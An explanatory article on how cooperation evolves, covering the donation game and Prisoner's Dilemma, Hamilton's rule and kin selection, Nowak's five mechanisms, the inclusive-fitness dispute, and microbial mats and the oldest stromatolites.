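# How Cooperation Evolved, from Microbial Colonies to Human Reciprocity, and What AI Designers Can Use

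## What is cooperation, and why does natural selection make it a puzzle?

In evolutionary biology, cooperation is behaviour that benefits another individual and that natural selection has favoured at least partly because of that benefit. It occurs at every scale of life. In chains of the cyanobacterium *Anabaena*, about one cell in ten specialises in supplying its neighbours with usable nitrogen (Wingreen and Levin, 2006, *Cooperation among Microorganisms*). Meerkats carry scorpions to pups that are not their own. Worker ants raise a queen's brood and have no young themselves.

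Natural selection spreads traits whose bearers leave more offspring than their rivals. An animal that gives food or time to another has less for its own young, and a neighbour that accepts the help and gives none back should leave more offspring than the helper. Biologists since Darwin have tried to explain why such takers have not replaced helpers everywhere.

### What counts as cooperation

An act that benefits another individual is not necessarily cooperation. Elephant dung feeds dung beetles, but elephants defecate to get rid of waste and would do so if there were no beetles. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007), a paper written to clarify the field's vocabulary, uses this example to show why a definition of cooperation has to mention selection. The dung is a **by-product benefit**, a benefit to another that arises from an act selected only because it serves the actor.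 Anyone who took it for cooperation would mistakenly look for ways in which the elephant's gut has adapted to the needs of beetles.

Helpful byproducts are easier to mistake for cooperation in microbes, because cells leak many substances that other cells can eat. West and colleagues imagine two species of bacteria, A and B, that feed on each other's waste. Both benefit, but neither is cooperating, because each would excrete the same substance if it lived alone. But suppose the A cells that excrete the most leave the most descendants, because well-fed B cells excrete more of what A eats. If A's output rises over many generations for this reason, the extra output is cooperation.

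A biologist who knew only that the two species grow better together than apart could not tell which of these histories explained it, so a cell eating its neighbour's waste is not evidence that the neighbour evolved to feed it. The biologist would have to show that A makes more of the substance than its own upkeep requires, and that A cells which make more of it do better because B thrives. West and colleagues ask what maintains the trait now, whatever first produced it, and they admit that this can be hard to determine.

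**Altruism** is cooperation that lowers the actor's own lifetime reproductive success. The sterile worker ant is the usual example. *Cooperation In the Field* (Haret, 2023) describes another, the slime mould. When food runs short, these single-celled amoebas gather into a stalk with a ball of spores on top. The stalk cells die, while the spores start new populations.

This definition counts effects over a lifetime. A vampire bat that gives blood to a hungry roost-mate tonight may be fed next month when its own hunt fails. If the bat gains more over its life than it gave up, its gift was not altruistic. For this reason West and colleagues dislike the term "reciprocal altruism", which the biologist Robert Trivers coined in 1971 for the trading of favours. Foster (2008), in *Altruism*, has a broader definition of altruism, which includes acts that leave the actor's reproduction unchanged.

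Many cases of cooperation fall between altruism and mutual benefit. A meerkat that feeds the dominant female's pups is helping them, but if more surviving pups make the group larger and safer, the helper may eventually have more offspring of its own. Researchers are still working out how much of the help in such species is altruism.

**Mutualism** is an interaction between two species in which both gain. For example, a bee gets food from a flower and carries its pollen. *The evolution of cooperation*, a John Templeton Foundation white paper that surveys the field, uses the term more broadly, for any trait that benefits both actor and recipient, even if they belong to the same species. West and colleagues use it only for interactions between species. Mutual gain does not prove that either party is cooperating. The two bacteria that live on each other's unmodified waste both benefit, but each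 is only getting rid of its own waste.

### Why defectors win

The white paper explains the puzzle with some imaginary spiders. Each spider gathers food for a communal pot, and all of them eat from it. Then a mutant hatches that eats from the pot but never adds to it. It avoids the effort and danger of gathering, so it leaves more offspring than the others, and its offspring inherit the habit. Eventually none of the spiders contribute, and the pot is empty. They would all have been better off if they had kept sharing, but natural selection can't favor a trait for its future benefits, and in each generation the spiders that didn't contribute left more offspring.

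The donation game puts numbers on this story. Each of two players chooses whether to pay a cost c so that the other receives a larger benefit b. A player who pays is a cooperator, and a player who takes the benefit of others' cooperation and pays nothing is a defector. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, writes a player's four possible payoffs as b − c, −c, b and 0. With b = 3 and c = 1, in units of reproductive success, a player earns:

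| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

A player in the donation game gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if both defect, each gets nothing, instead of the 2 each would get if both cooperated. The game is therefore a simple case of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the Dilemma*, define by the ranking of its payoffs. From highest to lowest, these are the payoffs for exploiting a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and being exploited.

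Now take a large population in which everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else (a "well-mixed" population), and let x be the fraction of cooperators. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and earns b − c. With probability 1 − x it meets a defector and loses c. Its average payoff is

x(b − c) − (1 − x)c = bx − c.

A defector earns b when it meets a cooperator and nothing otherwise, so its average payoff is bx, which is c more than a cooperator's. This difference doesn't depend on x, so cooperators do worse by the same amount whether they are common or rare.

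The average payoff across the whole population is (b − c)x, or 2x with these numbers, and it falls along with the cooperators:

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10% | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A defector in the half-and-half population earns less (1.5) than a cooperator did when nine-tenths of the population cooperated (1.7). Defectors reduce their own earnings as they spread, but they keep spreading because selection depends on how well individuals do relative to their contemporaries.

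The speed at which cooperators decline does not depend on the benefit b. In the replicator equation, the standard model of such change, a strategy's share grows or shrinks according to how far its payoff is above or below the population's average. For cooperators that difference is −c(1 − x), so their share x changes at the rate −cx(1 − x). When defectors replace an all-cooperator population, each individual's payoff falls from b − c to 0. With c = 1, raising b from 3 to 300 increases that loss from 2 to 299 but does not slow the cooperators' disappearance. Cooperators do slightly worse in a small population, because a cooperator cannot receive the benefit it provides. Among ten individuals with b = 3, the payoff gap between defectors and cooperators is 1.33 instead of 1.

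In this case, selection drives average fitness down to zero. The statistician Ronald Fisher's well-known theorem that selection raises average fitness applies when each type has a fixed fitness, but here an individual's fitness depends on who else is in the population.

Larger groups face the same problem in the public goods game. Four players each receive one unit, which they may keep or put into a common pot. An experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. Each contributed unit therefore gives every player 0.4, including the giver. The giver loses 0.6 overall, while the group's total rises by 0.6. If all four contribute, each ends with 1.6. If one holds back, that player ends with 2.2 and the three contributors with 1.2 each. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps their one unit.

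A contributor loses in this game whenever the multiplier is smaller than the number of players, but gains when it is larger, so cooperation is then no puzzle. West and colleagues describe a pair in which each unit contributed becomes three, and 1.5 returns to the giver. A partner who gives nothing still does better than the giver, but the giver is better off for having given, whatever the partner does. Since selection compares individuals across the whole breeding population, this kind of giving spreads without any additional mechanism.

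The snowdrift game, which Taylor and Nowak mention, is one intermediate case. Two drivers are stuck behind the same snowdrift. Getting home is worth 3 to each, and clearing the road reduces a driver's payoff by 1 if he shovels alone, or by 0.5 if they share the work. A driver does better to stay in the car if the other shovels (3 against 2.5), but to shovel if the other refuses (2 against 0). In a well-mixed population with these payoffs, selection leads to a stable mix of four cooperators to every defector.

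The argument that defectors win assumes that payoffs are ranked as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It also assumes that players meet at random, whether they cooperate or defect, and that they don't remember one another or know one another's reputations. Cooperation can survive when some of these assumptions fail, and theorists have worked out the conditions fairly exactly.

### Darwin, Huxley and Kropotkin

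Darwin recognized the problem, though he did not have the algebra to describe it. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859) he used "struggle for existence" loosely, to include a plant's struggle against drought and the dependence of one creature on another. Sterile worker insects worried him because selection seemed unable to shape an animal that leaves no offspring. He answered that selection could act on the family as well as on the individual, since a colony with useful workers produces more fertile relatives of those workers. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) he argued that a tribe whose members readily helped and defended one another would defeat other tribes. He also saw that the bravest men would die more often in war and leave fewer children than the men who hung back, which is the same difficulty the spiders pose.

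In an 1888 essay on the struggle for existence in human society, Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender in Britain, compared the animal world to a gladiators' show. He supposed that early humans had lived in a war of each against all outside the family. Huxley thought that society and morality exist to restrain this struggle, and in his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893) he urged people to resist the natural process instead of imitating it.

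Peter Kropotkin, a Russian geographer and anarchist, thought Huxley was wrong about animals. He had travelled through Siberia and northern Manchuria in the 1860s expecting to find bitter competition within species, but mostly found animals struggling against snow, frost and hunger, often in groups. He replied to Huxley in a series of essays that became *Mutual Aid: A Factor of Evolution* (1902). Kropotkin accepted that struggle was real, but argued that mutual aid is also a factor in evolution and that the species that practise it most tend to flourish. He had no answer to the problem of the mutant spider, because the benefit to a species does not explain why a member that takes aid and offers none should fail to spread.

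### Is cooperation a principle of evolution?

A modern successor to Kropotkin's "factor" comes from Nowak, a mathematical biologist at Harvard, who ended his 2006 paper by proposing that biologists count "natural cooperation" as a fundamental principle of evolution, beside mutation and natural selection. He argued that each new level of organisation appears when units that used to compete begin to cooperate, as genes do in genomes, cells in bodies and insects in colonies. Taylor and Nowak repeated the proposal a year later and extended it to the origin of life and of human language.

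Popular accounts made the claim stronger. The publisher's description of *SuperCooperators*, a popular book by Nowak and Highfield, presents cooperation, "not competition", as the key to the evolution of complexity. Discover's *The Cooperation Instinct* describes Nowak's view that cooperation is a driver of evolution as well as a product of it.

The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne objected in a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, *New book shows that humans are genetically nice ergo Jesus* (2011), a week before Nowak's book came out. He had not yet read the book and was responding to Nowak's remarks in a newspaper interview. Coyne argued that cooperation is a behaviour that either evolves by natural selection, which requires cooperators to out-reproduce non-cooperators, or is something complex creatures such as humans impose on one another socially. In his view, it is not a third principle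 alongside selection in either case.

The two sides disagree less about the biology than their language suggests. Taylor and Nowak themselves write that "Selection can lead to cooperation", just after observing that mutation can lead to selection. A possible reply to Coyne is that selection also depends on something that comes before it, yet nobody removes it from the list of evolutionary forces for that reason. But the parallel is imperfect, because mutation and selection act on every inherited trait, and cooperation is one of those traits. The donation game also makes "force" an awkward word for cooperation, because cooperators left to themselves in a well-mixed population only decline. Anything that prevents their decline has to come from how individuals meet and what they know about each other. In Nowak's favour, mutation and selection could presumably have gone on for ever among single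 replicating molecules, and naming them does not explain why life has bodies and societies.

Some of this disagreement is about what deserves the name "principle", which no fossil or experiment will settle. Evidence could bear on the claim about construction, though, because that claim concerns the order of events. Mitochondria, the structures that supply complex cells with energy, descend from a bacterium that another cell took in, perhaps 1.8 billion years ago. If the two partners had already evolved to feed each other before the merger, cooperation helped to build the new level. If the bacterium began as a meal or a parasite and evolved to serve its host only after it was trapped inside, something else built the new level and cooperation came later.

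Living cells raise the same issue. The Marine Biological Laboratory's *She Loves Me, She Loves Me Not*, a press release about a study of the giant single-celled organism *Stentor*, calls cooperative organisation among cells a potential force in the evolution of multicellular life. The study concerns the water currents that *Stentor* make when they feed together. If each cell drives water only to feed itself, and its neighbour happens to catch more food as a result, the gain is a by-product benefit like the elephant's dung, and a first step towards bodies would have needed no cooperation in the strict sense. Nowak's claim that cooperation builds new levels of organisation would gain support if the cells drove more water than was worthwhile for their own feeding, and selection maintained the surplus because it helped their neighbours. It would also gain support if clumps of cells in laboratory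 lineages developed specialised parts only where selection favoured helping. If such parts appeared just as readily without that selection, the claim would be in doubt.

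## Under what conditions does cooperation survive selection?

Cooperators lose in a well-mixed population because everyone is equally likely to receive help, but only cooperators lose fitness by providing it. They can survive if more of the help goes to other cooperators, and if they gain more fitness from this extra help than they lose by helping. Kinship, repeated meetings, reputation, fixed neighbours and separate groups can all bring cooperators this extra help, though each requires different things of the organisms.

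### Assortment and Hamilton's rule

**Assortment** is the tendency of cooperators to meet other cooperators more often than chance would bring about. Nowak models it by supposing that a player meets its own type in a fraction r of its encounters and a random member of the population in the rest. Let x again be the share of cooperators in the population. A cooperator earns b − c in its assorted encounters and bx − c on average in its random ones, so its average payoff is

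r(b − c) + (1 − r)(bx − c) = rb + (1 − r)bx − c.

A defector earns nothing in its assorted encounters, because it meets another defector, and bx on average in the random ones. Its average is (1 − r)bx. Subtracting this from the cooperator's payoff leaves

rb − c.

The share x has dropped out, so whatever their starting share, cooperators spread if rb is greater than c and decline if it is smaller. In a well-mixed population, r = 0, which gives cooperators the familiar disadvantage of c. If b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators spread only if r is greater than one third.

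The condition rb > c is **Hamilton's rule**, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. In his version, r is relatedness, which measures how much more likely two individuals are to share a gene than two drawn at random from the population. The r in the assortment model is the same quantity, because a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability r + (1 − r)x and a defector's partner with probability (1 − r)x, a difference of r.

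Parents pass on one of their two copies of each gene, so a rare gene in one full sibling has a one-half chance of being in the other. Clones, such as the cells that descend from one bacterium by division, share all their genes apart from new mutations. The John Templeton Foundation white paper takes an animal that gives up two offspring so that a sibling can have ten more. The same sacrifice has different results for other relatives:

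| Recipient | Relatedness r | rb − c, with b = 10 and c = 2 | Benefit needed to repay a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1 | 8 | more than 2 |
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 3 | more than 4 |
| Cousin | 1/8 | −0.75 | more than 16 |

Biologists call this process **kin selection**. Hamilton also defined an individual's **inclusive fitness**, which counts how its behaviour affects its own reproduction and that of others. Each effect on another individual is multiplied by the relatedness between the two.

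Hamilton's rule leaves out some of the genetics of real families. In *Survival cost sharing among altruistic full siblings in Mendelian population*, a mathematical model of such families, selfishness was always stable when the rule's condition was not met. But the stability of altruism also depended on family size and on how the gene worked. The requirements for stable altruism were stricter in larger families. They were easier to meet when the gene for altruism was recessive, meaning that it had an effect only in individuals with two copies, because there were fewer altruists for selfish siblings to exploit.

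Assortment doesn't require kinship or partner recognition. Garcia, Doulcier and De Monte (2015), in *The evolution of adhesiveness as a social adaptation*, modelled unrelated cells that make a glue at the expense of their own reproduction. In each generation, the cells land at random in patches, and each cell has one chance to stick to a founder cell. The stickier the two cells are, the more likely they are to attach. Groups with more glue hold together better, which benefits every member. A cell that makes little glue gives up less reproduction, but it is more often left alone, without any group benefit. In this model, stickiness could evolve by small steps only if the cells already had a minimum amount of it. Below that threshold, it declined until every cell lived alone.

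### Five rules

Nowak's 2006 paper gives one condition for each of five mechanisms. With b = 3 and c = 1 they are:

| Mechanism | Condition | What it requires here |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | r > c/b, where r is relatedness | r above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity | w > c/b, where w is the chance of another round with the same partner | w above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | q > c/b, where q is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation | q above 1/3 |
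| Network reciprocity | b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours | fewer than 3 neighbours |
| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum group size and m the number of groups | n less than twice m |

The list is not complete. Nowak also mentions "green beard" models, in which cooperators recognise each other by an arbitrary label, and games that players can decline to join. He doesn't count punishment as a separate mechanism, because in every model he knew, punishment needed reputation, networks or groups to evolve.

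### Repeated meetings and reputations

Direct reciprocity means helping those who have helped you. Its simplest form is tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. After each round, the pair plays another with probability w, so they play 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players each earn b − c per round, or (b − c)/(1 − w) in total on average. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player earns b in the first round and nothing after that.

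A population of tit-for-tat players can therefore resist defectors if

(b − c)/(1 − w) > b,

which simplifies to w > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, w must exceed one third, or an average of one and a half rounds per pair. At exactly one third, the tit-for-tat player and the defector both earn 3. At w = 0.9, a pair plays ten rounds on average, and the tit-for-tat player earns 20 to the defector's 3.

This condition explains how reciprocity can last once it is common, but not how it starts. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses c in its first round with each of them and gets nothing back, however large w is. Tit-for-tat players do better than defectors only when they make up more than one eighteenth of the population at w = 0.9, or more than half at w = 0.5.

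In a small population, chance can carry a rare strategy past such a threshold. Nowak compares a single tit-for-tat player with a mutant whose strategy makes no difference. If the game has only a small effect on reproduction, the tit-for-tat player is more likely to take over only if tit-for-tat would earn more than defection when it makes up one third of the population. With b = 3 and c = 1, this requires w to be above 0.6. These calculations also assume that nobody makes a mistake. Mistakes matter a great deal for tit-for-tat and have led theorists to more forgiving strategies.

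Tit-for-tat players meet partners at random, but their help is assorted because they help a defector once and another tit-for-tat player in every round. Garcia and colleagues observe that such behaviour requires players to collect and interpret information about others. They think it explains elaborate forms of cooperation better than it explains the first cooperative groups.

Indirect reciprocity means helping those known to have helped others, so it doesn't require the same two individuals to meet twice. In Nowak's version, helping gives the recipient b and takes c from the helper. A cooperator helps everyone except partners it knows to be defectors, and it knows a partner's reputation with probability q. Among cooperators, a cooperator earns b − c and a defector earns b(1 − q), so the cooperator does better if q > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator earns 2. A defector earns 1.5 if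 cooperators know half of all reputations, but 2.25 if they know only a quarter, which lets defectors invade.

Apart from a constant factor, the payoffs are the same as in the repeated game with q in place of w, so a few cooperators among defectors have the same difficulty spreading. The model also assumes that every reputation is either good or bad and that everyone agrees on which. Nowak wrote in 2006 that nobody had exactly analysed the more realistic case, in which reputations come in degrees and people disagree about them. He suspected that only humans practise indirect reciprocity in its full form, because gossip requires language.

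### Neighbours

Organisms that stay in one place interact with the same few neighbours, and their offspring settle nearby. Cooperators therefore end up in clusters, where they help each other without having to remember or recognise anyone. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied this for networks in which each individual has k neighbours. A cooperator loses c for each neighbour it has, and each neighbour gains b. If the population is large and the game has only a small effect on reproduction, cooperation is favoured when b/c > k. On a square grid, where each individual has four neighbours, b must be more than four times c.

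The rule also depends on how individuals replace each other. It holds for "death-birth" updating, in which a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, with fitter neighbours more likely to win. To see why this matters, suppose a block of cooperators sits next to a block of defectors on a ring, where k = 2, with b = 3 and c = 1. The cooperator at the border loses 2 by helping both neighbours and receives 3 from the one that cooperates, so it nets 1. The defector beside it gets 3. Away from the border, cooperators get 4 and defectors 0.

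If the border defector dies, its place goes to a child of either the border cooperator, who earns 1, or the next defector along, who earns 0. If the border cooperator dies, the competitors for its place are a cooperator who earns 4 and a defector who earns 3. Cooperators have better odds both times, so their block tends to grow. In both cases, they have the advantage when b > 2c, which is the rule with k = 2.

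If the order is reversed, an individual first reproduces, with better odds for fitter ones, and its child then replaces a random neighbour. Only the two individuals at the border between cooperators and defectors can move it, and there the defector's payoff of 3 beats the cooperator's 1. Raising b doesn't help, because each of the two has one cooperating neighbour and gains equally, leaving the defector ahead by 2c. The cooperators are as clustered as before but now lose, so assortment is not enough if the individuals at the edge of a cluster compete only with each other.

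### Groups and kin

Group selection is the idea that groups compete as well as individuals. In the model behind Nowak's fifth rule, cooperators help only members of their own group, and offspring stay in their parent's group. When a group reaches its maximum size, it sometimes splits in two, and another group, picked at random, dies out. Defectors reproduce faster than cooperators in any mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster than groups of defectors, so they split more often.

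The condition b/c > 1 + n/m assumes that groups rarely split, that there are many of them, and that the game affects reproduction only slightly. With 20 groups (m) of at most 10 members (n), the benefit must be more than 1.5 times the cost. Migration lets defectors move into cooperative groups, which raises the threshold by µ, the average number of migrants a group accepts during its lifetime. If b = 3 and c = 1, selection favors cooperation in these groups only if µ is below 1.5. When there are few groups, the more exact condition replaces m with m − 2. With the same b and c, groups of at most 10 and no migration, cooperation then requires at least 8 groups, instead of the 6 that the simpler formula suggests.

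Nowak noticed that this condition becomes Hamilton's rule if r is m/(m + n). With 20 groups of 10, r is two thirds, so rb > c again requires a benefit of more than 1.5 times the cost. In this model, kin selection and group selection give the same condition for cooperation.

In the earlier sibling example, suppose there are 16 animals in 8 pairs, and half of the animals are helpers, each of which gives up 2 offspring so that its sibling can have 10 more. With r = 1/2, the typical arrangement is three pairs with two helpers, two mixed pairs and three pairs with none. The kin selection account starts with the help that animals receive. Six of the eight helpers have a helpful sibling, but only two of the eight non-helpers do. Helpers therefore gain an average of 5 more offspring from their siblings' help than non-helpers do. Each helper gives up 2 offspring, so helpers have an average of 3 more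 offspring than non-helpers overall.

The group selection account first compares pairs. A pair of helpers gains 16 offspring in total, a mixed pair 8, and a pair without helpers none. If the members of each pair split these gains equally, helpers would average 6 more than non-helpers, because more of them are in productive pairs. But in a mixed pair, the helper loses 2 and its sibling gains 10, instead of each gaining 4. This reduces the helpers' average lead by 3, so they are again 3 ahead. If the animals formed pairs at random, helpers would be 2 behind in both accounts.

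The kin selection and group selection accounts agree as long as both count the offspring of every individual in the whole population. Their agreement does not support the older idea that a trait spreads because it is good for the species. For cooperation to spread, groups must differ enough in how many cooperators they contain to outweigh what cooperators lose inside their groups. A biologist may still prefer one account because it is easier to measure relatedness, or easier to observe groups growing and dying out.

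### The dispute over inclusive fitness

Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) argued in *The Evolution of Eusociality* that biologists could do without inclusive fitness. In eusocial species, some individuals give up some or all of their own reproduction to raise the offspring of others, as worker ants do. Kin selection had been the leading explanation of eusociality for four decades. Nowak and colleagues held that inclusive fitness works only under strict assumptions, such as interactions in pairs, effects that simply add up, and weak selection. Standard models of natural selection don't need those assumptions, and they thought inclusive fitness added no biological insight to these models. They offered a model in which offspring evolve to stay and help their mother if the benefit is large enough.

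*Nature* printed five critical replies and a response to them in March 2011, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Big dust-up about kin selection* (2011). *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality*, by Abbot, Abe and colleagues (2011), is the best known of the replies and had 137 signatories, including Coyne, who wrote that post. They replied that inclusive fitness is part of standard theory, because it only divides natural selection into effects on an individual's own reproduction and effects through relatives. In their view, the strict assumptions belong to particular models, which researchers simplify to keep the mathematics manageable, and the 2010 model made simplifying assumptions too.

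Abbot and colleagues also defended the record of inclusive fitness theory, mainly with research on sex allocation, the division of a parent's investment between sons and daughters. For instance, when brothers compete for mates, an extra son mostly takes matings from his brothers, so the theory predicts that a mother will produce more daughters. Abbot and colleagues report that the theory has explained up to 96% of the variation in sex ratios in comparisons between species, and 66% within species. The average for studies in ecology and evolution is 5.4%. Comparing the theory's best results with an average for the whole field favors the theory, but the results are still strong, which counts against the claim that it adds nothing.

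Their other main example is that eusociality has evolved only in monogamous lineages. A daughter is as closely related to a full sibling as to her own offspring (r = 1/2 for each). If her mother has only one mate, the daughter spreads more of her genes by helping once she can raise even slightly more siblings than offspring. If her mother has many mates, most of those siblings are half-siblings (r = 1/4), and the daughter may have to raise up to twice as many siblings as offspring for helping to be the better option.

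The 2010 model assumed that mothers mate with only one male. This held relatedness fixed, so the model could not show that relatedness doesn't matter. Xiaoyun Liao, Stephen Rong and David Queller later varied relatedness and other assumptions in the same model. *New paper shows that Nowak et al. were wrong* (2015), a post on Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, reports that they found the model's three major claims about eusociality to be false. Coyne is not neutral in this dispute, but varying relatedness was the right way to test whether it matters.

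### A general form of Hamilton's rule

Part of the dispute is about what b and c mean. They can be the actual benefit and cost of an act, or a researcher can estimate them with a linear regression that predicts individuals' number of offspring from their own genes and their partners' genes. If b and c are regression estimates, rb > c holds exactly when the gene became more common in that generation. If they are the actual benefit and cost, the rule can be wrong when the effects of helping don't simply add up.

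For example, suppose a helper pays 1 and gives its partner 1, but if both partners help, each gains another 2. Let r be 1/4. Putting the real cost of 1 and the basic benefit of 1 into Hamilton's rule gives 0.25 − 1, which suggests that helpers always decline. In fact they decline only when they make up less than one sixth of the population, and spread when they make up more. Regression gets the direction right, but with odd values for b and c:

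| Share of helpers | Fitted b | Fitted c | rb − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.52 | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.48 | −0.48 | 1.10 |

The fitted cost falls from 0.48 to less than nothing, although every helper in every row paid 1.

van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, proposes a family of rules with extra terms for effects that don't add up. The rule for this example has one more term, for the extra benefit d when both partners help:

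rb + sd > c, where s = r + (1 − r)x.

With b = 1, d = 2 and c = 1, this version gives the threshold of one sixth. The terms b, c and d keep their real values whatever the share of helpers. David Queller first suggested this version in 1985. If d is zero, the rule becomes the ordinary Hamilton's rule. Other terms can cover other patterns, such as help that matters less as the recipient gets more of it.

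van Veelen uses this to explain why the argument has lasted so long. Defenders of Hamilton's rule insist that its regression form is always correct, and they are right. But so is a much cruder rule, which fits offspring numbers only to an individual's own genes and ignores its partners entirely. No one would use that rule to explain helping, so being always correct can't be a reason to prefer Hamilton's. Critics keep producing cases in which effects don't add up, and they are right that a single fixed b and c can't describe them. van Veelen concludes that researchers should stop asking whether Hamilton's rule holds and find out which terms a particular behaviour needs.

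Benjamin Allen, a mathematician who wrote a 2017 critique of Hamilton's rule with Nowak, Wilson and Alex McAvoy, welcomed this result. But in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (2025), he points out that the new method, like the old regression, does not predict the outcome of selection when a researcher applies it to data, because the researcher has to know how many offspring everyone had before fitting the equation. To predict future selection, a biologist needs independent evidence of how much helping lowers the helper's reproduction, how much it raises the recipient's, and how those effects change as helpers become more common.

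## What do stromatolites show about the earliest cooperation?

Stromatolites are layered rocks, most of them built by microbial mats. Some contain the oldest widely accepted traces of life, and in *SuperCooperators* Nowak and Highfield treat them as the first stage in the rise of cooperation. If they are right, cells were helping one another about 3.5 billion years ago. Judging that claim requires knowing what the cells in a mat do for one another and how much evidence of it survives in rock.

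### How a mat builds rock

A microbial mat is a thick, layered biofilm. In a biofilm, microbes stick to each other or to a surface with the help of a slimy matrix, which they usually secrete themselves. Römling (2022) writes in *Is biofilm formation intrinsic to the origin of life?* that up to 80% of microorganisms naturally grow in biofilms.

In shallow water, currents drop sand and mud onto a mat. The grains stick to the slime and block the light that cyanobacteria need. These bacteria photosynthesise and give off oxygen, as plants do. According to *Microbialites*, an online history of such rocks, threadlike cyanobacteria glide up through the settling sand and glue the grains in place with their slime. Other microbes stay behind and eat the old slime and dead cells. Each round adds a thin layer, and only the top of the pile is alive.

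Minerals then cement the layers. Seawater contains dissolved calcium and bicarbonate, which can react to form solid calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of limestone:

Ca²⁺ + 2HCO₃⁻ → CaCO₃ + CO₂ + H₂O

Photosynthesis removes carbon dioxide from the water, which drives this reaction to the right. Microbes that breathe oxygen put carbon dioxide back and can dissolve the carbonate. Microbes that use sulfate in place of oxygen release bicarbonate, which can help more carbonate to form. Whether a mat turns to stone depends on the balance of these activities.

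The cement is a by-product benefit at most. Cyanobacteria take up carbon dioxide to make sugar, and would do so even if no rock formed. Slime is a better candidate for cooperation, because a cell uses sugar and energy to make it and its neighbours can use it too.

### Inside a living mat

Light fades within a few millimetres of a mat's surface, and oxygen runs out at about the same depth. Different microbes live at different depths as a result, often in visible green, purple and black bands. Some of them are archaea, single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but belong to a separate branch of life. A typical mat, from the top down, contains:

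| Layer | Microbes | What they take in | What they give off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green surface | Cyanobacteria | Light, water, carbon dioxide | Oxygen, sugars |
| Surface and just below | Oxygen-breathing bacteria | Oxygen, organic matter | Carbon dioxide |
| Purple band | Purple sulfur bacteria | Hydrogen sulfide, carbon dioxide, light that cyanobacteria don't absorb | Sulfur, sulfate |
| Dark, oxygen-free layers | Fermenters | Dead cells, old slime | Hydrogen, acetate, carbon dioxide |
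| Dark, oxygen-free layers | Sulfate-reducing bacteria | Sulfate, hydrogen, acetate | Hydrogen sulfide, bicarbonate |
| Deepest layers | Methanogens, a kind of archaea | Hydrogen and carbon dioxide, or small carbon compounds | Methane |

Sulfate reducers give off the sulfide that purple bacteria need, and purple bacteria turn it back into the sulfate that sulfate reducers need. Both gain, like the two imaginary bacteria that live on each other's waste, but this alone doesn't make either a cooperator.

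Some of the same wastes do harm. Oxygen poisons many of the microbes in the lower layers, and sulfide can poison cyanobacteria. At night photosynthesis stops, the mat uses up its oxygen, and sulfide spreads towards the surface. Microbes also compete for food. *Dynamics of archaea at fine spatial scales in Shark Bay mat microbiomes* (Wong, Visscher and colleagues, 2017) surveyed archaea at different depths in two kinds of mat from Shark Bay, a salty inlet in Western Australia where stromatolites still grow. In the smooth mats, it found methanogens that live on hydrogen, which sulfate reducers also use.

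Real mats contain too many kinds of microbe to list in a table. In coastal mats from Mexico's Yucatan Peninsula, *Microbial diversity of coastal microbial mats formations in karstic habitats* reports bacteria from 39 phyla, the broadest groups biologists sort them into, with cyanobacteria making up only 5 to 19% of the diversity. Many mat microbes can't make everything they need. *Microbial dark matter filling the niche in hypersaline microbial mats*, a study of Shark Bay microbes known mostly from their DNA, describes groups with very small genomes and incomplete pathways for building essential compounds. These microbes presumably get the compounds from other cells, living or dead, but only experiments can measure how often one species helps another.

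### How old are the oldest stromatolites?

Geologists date rocks of this age mainly from zircons, volcanic crystals in which uranium decays to lead at a known rate. It is harder to show that life made the structures, because minerals can form domes and wrinkles without microbes, and heat, pressure and weathering have altered most very old rocks.

The strongest early case comes from the 3.48-billion-year-old Dresser Formation in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. In *Nano-porous pyrite and organic matter in 3.5-billion-year-old stromatolites*, Baumgartner, Van Kranendonk and colleagues (2019) studied stromatolites drilled from below the weathered zone because they considered the surface rocks too weathered to prove a biological origin. The drilled stromatolites are mostly pyrite, an iron sulfide, full of tiny pores. The pyrite contains organic matter, including strands and filaments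 that look like the mineralised remains of a biofilm. Baumgartner and colleagues think sulfide converted an organic-rich mat into pyrite and preserved some of the mat inside. The layers also thicken over the crests of bends, where loose sediment would tend to slide off.

They also measured the organic matter's carbon isotopes. Carbon comes in a common light form, carbon-12, and a rarer heavy form, carbon-13. If R is the ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12, geologists report

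δ¹³C = (R in the sample ÷ R in a standard − 1) × 1000.

The result was −29.6 per mille, meaning the ratio was 2.96% lower than in the standard. Photosynthesis takes up carbon-12 more readily than carbon-13, so living things usually leave organic matter with values in this range. But chemical reactions in hot water can also make light organic carbon without life, and the Dresser rocks formed around hot springs. The isotope value would be weak evidence by itself, but it counts for more here because it comes from the same rocks as the filaments and the thickened layers.

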